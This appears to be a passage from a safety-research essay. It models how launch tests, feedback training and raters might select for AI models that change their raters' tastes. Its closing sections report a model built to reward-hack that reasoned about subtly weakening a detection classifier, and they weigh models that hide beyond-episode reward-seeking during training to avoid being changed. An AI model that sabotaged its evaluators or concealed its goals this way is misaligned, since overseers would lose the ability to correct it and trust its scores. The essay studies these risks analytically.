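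The part of the formula in square brackets is the share of the total benefit that arrives in time to count for the policy that created it. Over seven ratings, that share is only about 25%, and the rest goes to whichever model the person rates next. Over 50 ratings, the share is 80%.

Making the change more persistent therefore has little effect in a short test:

| Share of the change that survives each rating (ρ) | Gain, *T* = 1 | Gain, *T* = 7 | Gain, *T* = 50 |
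|---|---|---|---|
| 0.5 | 0 | 0.029 | 0.038 |
| 0.9 | 0 | 0.051 | 0.160 |
| 0.99 | 0 | 0.059 | 0.420 |

For comparison, about 40% of the persuasion effects that Hackenburg and colleagues measured remained after a month, which would correspond to a ρ of roughly 0.97 if people gave one rating a day.

The model's average over *T* ratings closely resembles engagement breadth, a measure that Meta uses in its launch tests. Nie and colleagues define it by recording whether each user was active in each period of the test week, and then averaging. If the periods are days, *T* is 7. If points are log-odds and half the users are active on a given day, a gain of 0.051 raises that share to 51.3%, a relative increase of about 2.5%. Meta's successful launches had increases of up to 8.8%, so an effect of this size could easily be part of an ordinary result.

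The immediate loss of reward, *c*, can also be zero or negative. Krueger and colleagues varied the corresponding quantity in their prisoner's dilemma. They called the incentives opposed when the behaviour that increases later reward reduces immediate reward, orthogonal when it leaves immediate reward unchanged, and compatible when it increases both. Flattery is probably compatible, since people often like it immediately. If so, ordinary single-response training will favour it whether or not it changes the raters. The later gain determines whether training favours a behaviour only when *c* is between zero and β times the average state.

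Repeated ratings of an anchor set could be used to estimate α and ρ, and a controlled switch could help estimate β. In the model, two groups would differ by 0.104 points just after a switch that followed seven ratings. This is about twice the average gain during the test because the state is highest at the end.

### When rivals share the raters

A policy's advantage is smaller if its rival shares the gain. Let φ be the share that the rival receives:

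$$\text{advantage} = (1-\varphi)\,\beta\,\bar{s}_T - c$$

If the same raters judge both models and have simply become more generous, φ is 1 and the advantage is −*c*. The policy that influenced the raters is then at a disadvantage to its rival, because only that policy lost *c* by influencing them.

Biologists have studied the same problem in organisms that improve an environment they share with others. Scheiner, Barfield and Holt (2022), in *The factors that favor adaptive habitat construction versus non‐adaptive environmental conditioning*, simulated 512 individuals divided into groups. Each could reduce its own chance of survival by up to 1% to improve its group's surroundings, and the improvement decayed between generations. When individuals could move to another group before the improvement affected their survival, groups of 32 barely improved their surroundings if the decay was fast.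 When individuals stayed long enough to benefit, all but the smallest groups improved their surroundings by similar amounts.

The simulations also suggest that longer-lasting effects do not always mean stronger selection. When individuals benefited before moving, they became more inclined to build as decay got faster, because slow decay left much of the benefit to later, less closely related individuals. Likewise, when a model changes its users for years, the model that replaces it also benefits. This may still help the first model's style spread if the replacement is a direct descendant with the same style, but not if it is a competitor's model.

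Most real cases involve partial sharing. In the earlier example of a taste for confident answers, candidate A gained 0.36 points from influencing the raters and a similar sibling gained 0.32, so φ is about 0.89. Over 50 ratings, A's advantage before subtracting any losses falls from 0.160 points to 0.018. If A also supplies only a quarter of the responses that the raters read, it falls to about 0.004, and almost any loss would outweigh it.

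Separate groups of users do not guarantee that φ is zero. Recommenders often keep learning during a test, and data from both groups may go into one training set. *Tackling Interference Induced by Data Training Loops in A/B Tests* (2023) shows that the updated model then differs from one trained on either group's data alone, which can distort the comparison. If version A's users come to prefer its style, their data can pull version B towards that style, giving B part of the benefit. This matters more for a product that updates every few hours, like Cursor's, than for a week-long test of two finished models.

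### Selection among whole models

The Price equation, which biologists use to track how a trait changes between generations, can also describe a series of launches:

$$\Delta\bar{\theta} = \mathrm{Cov}(w,\theta) + \mathrm{E}(w\,\Delta\theta)$$

Here θ is the trait, such as how strongly a model influences its users, and *w* is how many successors a candidate leaves relative to the average. The first term is the effect of selection, and the second accounts for any difference between the successors and the models they came from.

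Suppose four candidates have influence scores of 0.1, 0.2, 0.3 and 0.4, with an average of 0.25. The company launches the one that scored 0.4 and builds all its next candidates from it. The covariance term is 0.15, the winner's score minus the average. If engineers tone down the winner's style so that its successors average 0.3, the second term is −0.1 and the net change is 0.05. Meta's revised guidelines on emojis were a correction of this kind.

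Frank (2025), in *The Price equation reveals a universal force-metric-bias law of algorithmic learning*, argues that the Price equation covers gradient descent as well as natural selection. As the candidates concentrate around a single set of parameters, the covariance term becomes the slope of performance times a measure of how far the parameters can move. We can therefore ask whether a model's score rises with its influence on raters for both a training update and a launch decision. If an update counts only one immediate rating from a new rater, the later gain adds nothing to that slope.

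Frank stresses that the equation divides up change and is not an empirical hypothesis, so it cannot show how large the covariance is. It also does not distinguish a lead gained by changing users from one gained through immediate appeal.

If scores follow a normal distribution, the best of four candidates will on average score 1.03 standard deviations above the mean. Choosing that candidate shifts any other trait by an average of 1.03 standard deviations times the trait's correlation with the score. If influence has a correlation of 0.2 with the score, the chosen candidate will on average be 0.206 standard deviations above the mean in influence.

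| Candidates in the test | Average lead of the best score | Shift in influence at a correlation of 0.2 |
|---|---|---|
| 2 | 0.56 | 0.11 |
| 4 | 1.03 | 0.21 |
| 10 | 1.54 | 0.31 |
| 20 | 1.87 | 0.37 |

All figures are in standard deviations. Testing more candidates increases the shift, but each additional candidate adds less. The first row is probably closest to Meta's practice of testing one new version against the current one.

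The state model can provide the correlation. Suppose half of all possible candidates influence their users, influence does not otherwise lower a candidate's score, and everything else that affects the scores has a standard deviation of 0.4 points. A test with 50 ratings per user then gives a correlation of about 0.2, and the chance that the highest-scoring of four candidates influences its users rises from 50% to about 60%. With seven ratings per user, the correlation is 0.06 and the chance is about 53%. If influence did otherwise lower a candidate's score by 0.05 points, the chance would fall to about 50% in the shorter test and 57% in the longer one.

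Larger differences in quality between the candidates weaken the correlation, as do new features. When Meta let its chatbot generate images on request, engagement breadth rose by 1.7%, and letting it add images unprompted contributed to a further 2.1% rise. Gains like these can decide a launch without any change in users' standards. But small differences in influence may matter more when a company has run out of easy improvements.

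### Eight launches in a row

Meta deployed eight versions after its public launch. Simply adding eight steps of 0.206 gives about 1.6 standard deviations, which would be a large change in a model's character, but this total is probably far too high.

*Short-term Changes in the Mean*, a textbook chapter on breeding, gives the basic rule as *R* = *h*²*S*, where *R* is the change in the next generation, *h*² is the heritability and *S* is the difference between the selected parents and the whole population. The response to one generation of selection is reasonably predictable, but the response after many generations is much less so because selection changes the variation it acts on.

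Variation among language models depends on what engineers try. The successors of a single winner start out nearly alike, so a company has to create new differences before it can select again. If the spread in influence among the candidates halved with each launch, the eight steps would total only 0.41 of the original standard deviation. A shift of 0.2 standard deviations also matters little when the candidates are nearly identical, because the standard deviation itself is then small.

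Inheritance may also be incomplete. If each new set of candidates keeps half of the previous winner's departure from the base model, the winners' influence levels off at the same figure, 0.41. If nothing carries over, every winner is 0.206 above the base, and the gains don't accumulate across launches. Meta's chatbot, which inherits data and methods from earlier versions but not their weights, is somewhere in between.

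A total of 1.6 therefore requires full inheritance, new and equally varied candidates every month, and a correlation that stays at 0.2. The correlation would fall if staff noticed the trait and started to reject it.

### Comparing the channels

| Channel | How long a change persists | Sensitivity to the model's outputs | Who gets the credit | Number of selection steps | Evidence |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
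| Launch tests on users | Perhaps weeks in the user; until deletion in saved notes | Probably high, with daily use and personal conversations | Mostly the version that changed its users | About one a month at Meta | Good that tests can favour flattery; none that separates out changed users |
| Training on user feedback | As above | As above | No policy, where credit ends with one response | Up to several a day | Good on exploiting existing weaknesses; almost none on lasting change |
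| Returning paid raters | Unknown | Probably moderate, since they read to judge | All candidates that share the raters | One per round, weekly or slower in known cases | Indirect, from short experiments |
| Stored labels and reward models | Until the developer drops or replaces them | None of their own; they record changes in raters | Any policy that writes the favoured kind of answer | Very many updates, but among variations on one policy | Good on how labels shape policies; little on changed raters |
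| Advice between raters | Possibly as long as the team exists | Probably low, since one rater must first learn something and pass it on | All candidates | One per round | Anecdotal |

The table ranks the channels by how strongly each probably selects for influence in current designs. A ranking for drift would be quite different, and stored labels and reward models might well come first.

Launch tests rank first because they are the only channel in common use that clearly lets a version benefit from changing its own users. They have few steps and a crude score, but φ is close to zero and *T* can be 7 or more. This ranking could change depending on how much of a winner's lead comes from changed users, which nobody has measured. If both groups in a controlled switch gave the third model the same ratings from the first day, there would be little reason to rank launch tests first.

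Training on user feedback in a five-hour cycle allows about 144 updates a month, compared with one launch. Where developers have disclosed how far credit extends, it covers only one response or a few suggestions, so the number of updates hardly matters. But Cursor has not published this span for Composer, and neither has OpenAI for GPT-4o. If either company rewarded responses for what users did a week later, training on user feedback would probably select for influence more strongly than launch tests do, because even a tiny covariance would add up over so many updates.

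The paid-rater channel's low ranking depends on candidates sharing raters, as described above, which left candidate A with an advantage of 0.004 points. If a developer gave each candidate its own team and compared the teams' scores after 50 ratings each, the advantage would be 0.160, about 36 times as large. It is also unknown how long a rater's taste lasts. If it disappears over a weekend, the channel would drop to the bottom of the ranking.

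Stored labels and reward models can preserve annotators' tastes for years, but a reward model scores a response on its text, and within one training run the alternatives all have the same history. It is not known how often developers use reward models to choose among whole candidates, though Meta does so before its user tests. In such a comparison, a candidate that shares the style of the version annotators were used to could beat an unrelated rival before any user had tried either.

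Advice between raters comes last because it tends to work against selection. If people who judge A tell people who judge B that caveats are a bad sign, both groups come to dislike caveats and φ goes up. The exception would be if each candidate's team had a separate chat channel, because advice would then spread the influence only where it helps the model that caused it.

The top ranking seems fairly secure for now, although the effect could be small. No experiment has compared the last three, so their order rests almost entirely on reasoning about how pipelines work.

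### Does single-response training settle the matter?

A sceptic could say that none of this matters because RLHF scores one response at a time, which means that *T* = 1 in the state model and the gain is exactly zero. Even Meta's chatbot, which the company builds to keep people engaged, is trained this way. Nie and colleagues fix the earlier part of each conversation during reinforcement learning and optimise only the final response.

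The objection is largely right about training updates, which is why four of the five channels rank below launch tests. It does not hold for the launch decision, which is based on an average over days of use no matter how the candidates were trained.

The zero also depends on the policy not having influenced the rater before the comparison starts. Suppose A's users have had it for months, so their state is close to 1, while B's users are still at zero. A comparison using one rating per person then favours A by 0.2 points. The same correlation kept some of Krueger and colleagues' agents cooperating, but unreliably. It is therefore a reason for caution about short tests on long-standing users, not strong evidence that such tests usually go wrong.

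### Influence without selection

A more troubling objection is that a capable model could try to influence its future raters even though no update or launch ever rewarded it for this, because it might work out that a more lenient evaluator would be useful later. *Are AIs more likely to pursue on-episode or beyond-episode* distinguishes models that seek reward only in the current episode from models that seek it more widely, such as for every copy with the same weights. Training text may encourage the wider goal, because people usually refer to an AI by a single name, as if all its copies were one individual.

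The post describes one suggestive case. Researchers deliberately built a model that exploited flaws in its scoring, then asked it to write a prompt for a classifier that would detect such behaviour. The model reasoned about how to subtly weaken the classifier, even though nobody would apply it in that episode. The model was trying to influence a later evaluator without getting any credit for the result. As the post acknowledges, this is weak evidence about ordinary models because the researchers built this one to cheat.

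Selection still affects whether such behaviour survives. Trying to change an evaluator uses up actions and reasoning, and a monitor may occasionally punish it, so it should lower the current episode's score. This loss is *c* in the state model. But the post argues that current training setups seem to lack this pressure against the behaviour. If *c* is close to zero, single-response training neither creates nor removes it.

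For near-future models that seek reward, the post tentatively puts 55% on seeking it only within the episode, 25% on seeking it more widely and hiding this during training to avoid being changed, and 20% on seeking it more widely without hiding it. These figures are subjective judgments, and they apply only if a model seeks reward in the first place. They still suggest that reward-seeking beyond the episode is too likely to ignore.

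Selection for a behaviour does not determine the motive behind it. According to *The behavioral selection model for predicting AI motivations*, a pattern of thought gains influence over a model when the behaviour it causes leads training to strengthen it. Very different motives can meet this condition. A model might make its users dependent because it wants high ratings, because it wants to stay in use for the sake of some long-term goal, or because it has picked up a habit of being warm to everyone. A model with any of these motives could win the same launch test. A follow-up, *Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model*, adds that the account leaves out how reflection and deliberation might change a model's motives.

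Researchers can distinguish some of these motives by offering a model a high reward for behaviour that would lead its developers to retrain it. A model that cares only about reward should accept if it believes the offer. A refusal is hard to interpret, because a model that wants to keep its influence and a model that behaves well both have a reason to refuse.

The estimates of selection strength are therefore not an upper limit on how likely models are to influence their raters. If selection is the cause, having rival candidates share the same raters should help, because it removes the reward for influence. It would do much less to stop a model that has its own goals that lenient raters would serve. Anchor sets and controlled switches could detect changes in the raters in both cases.
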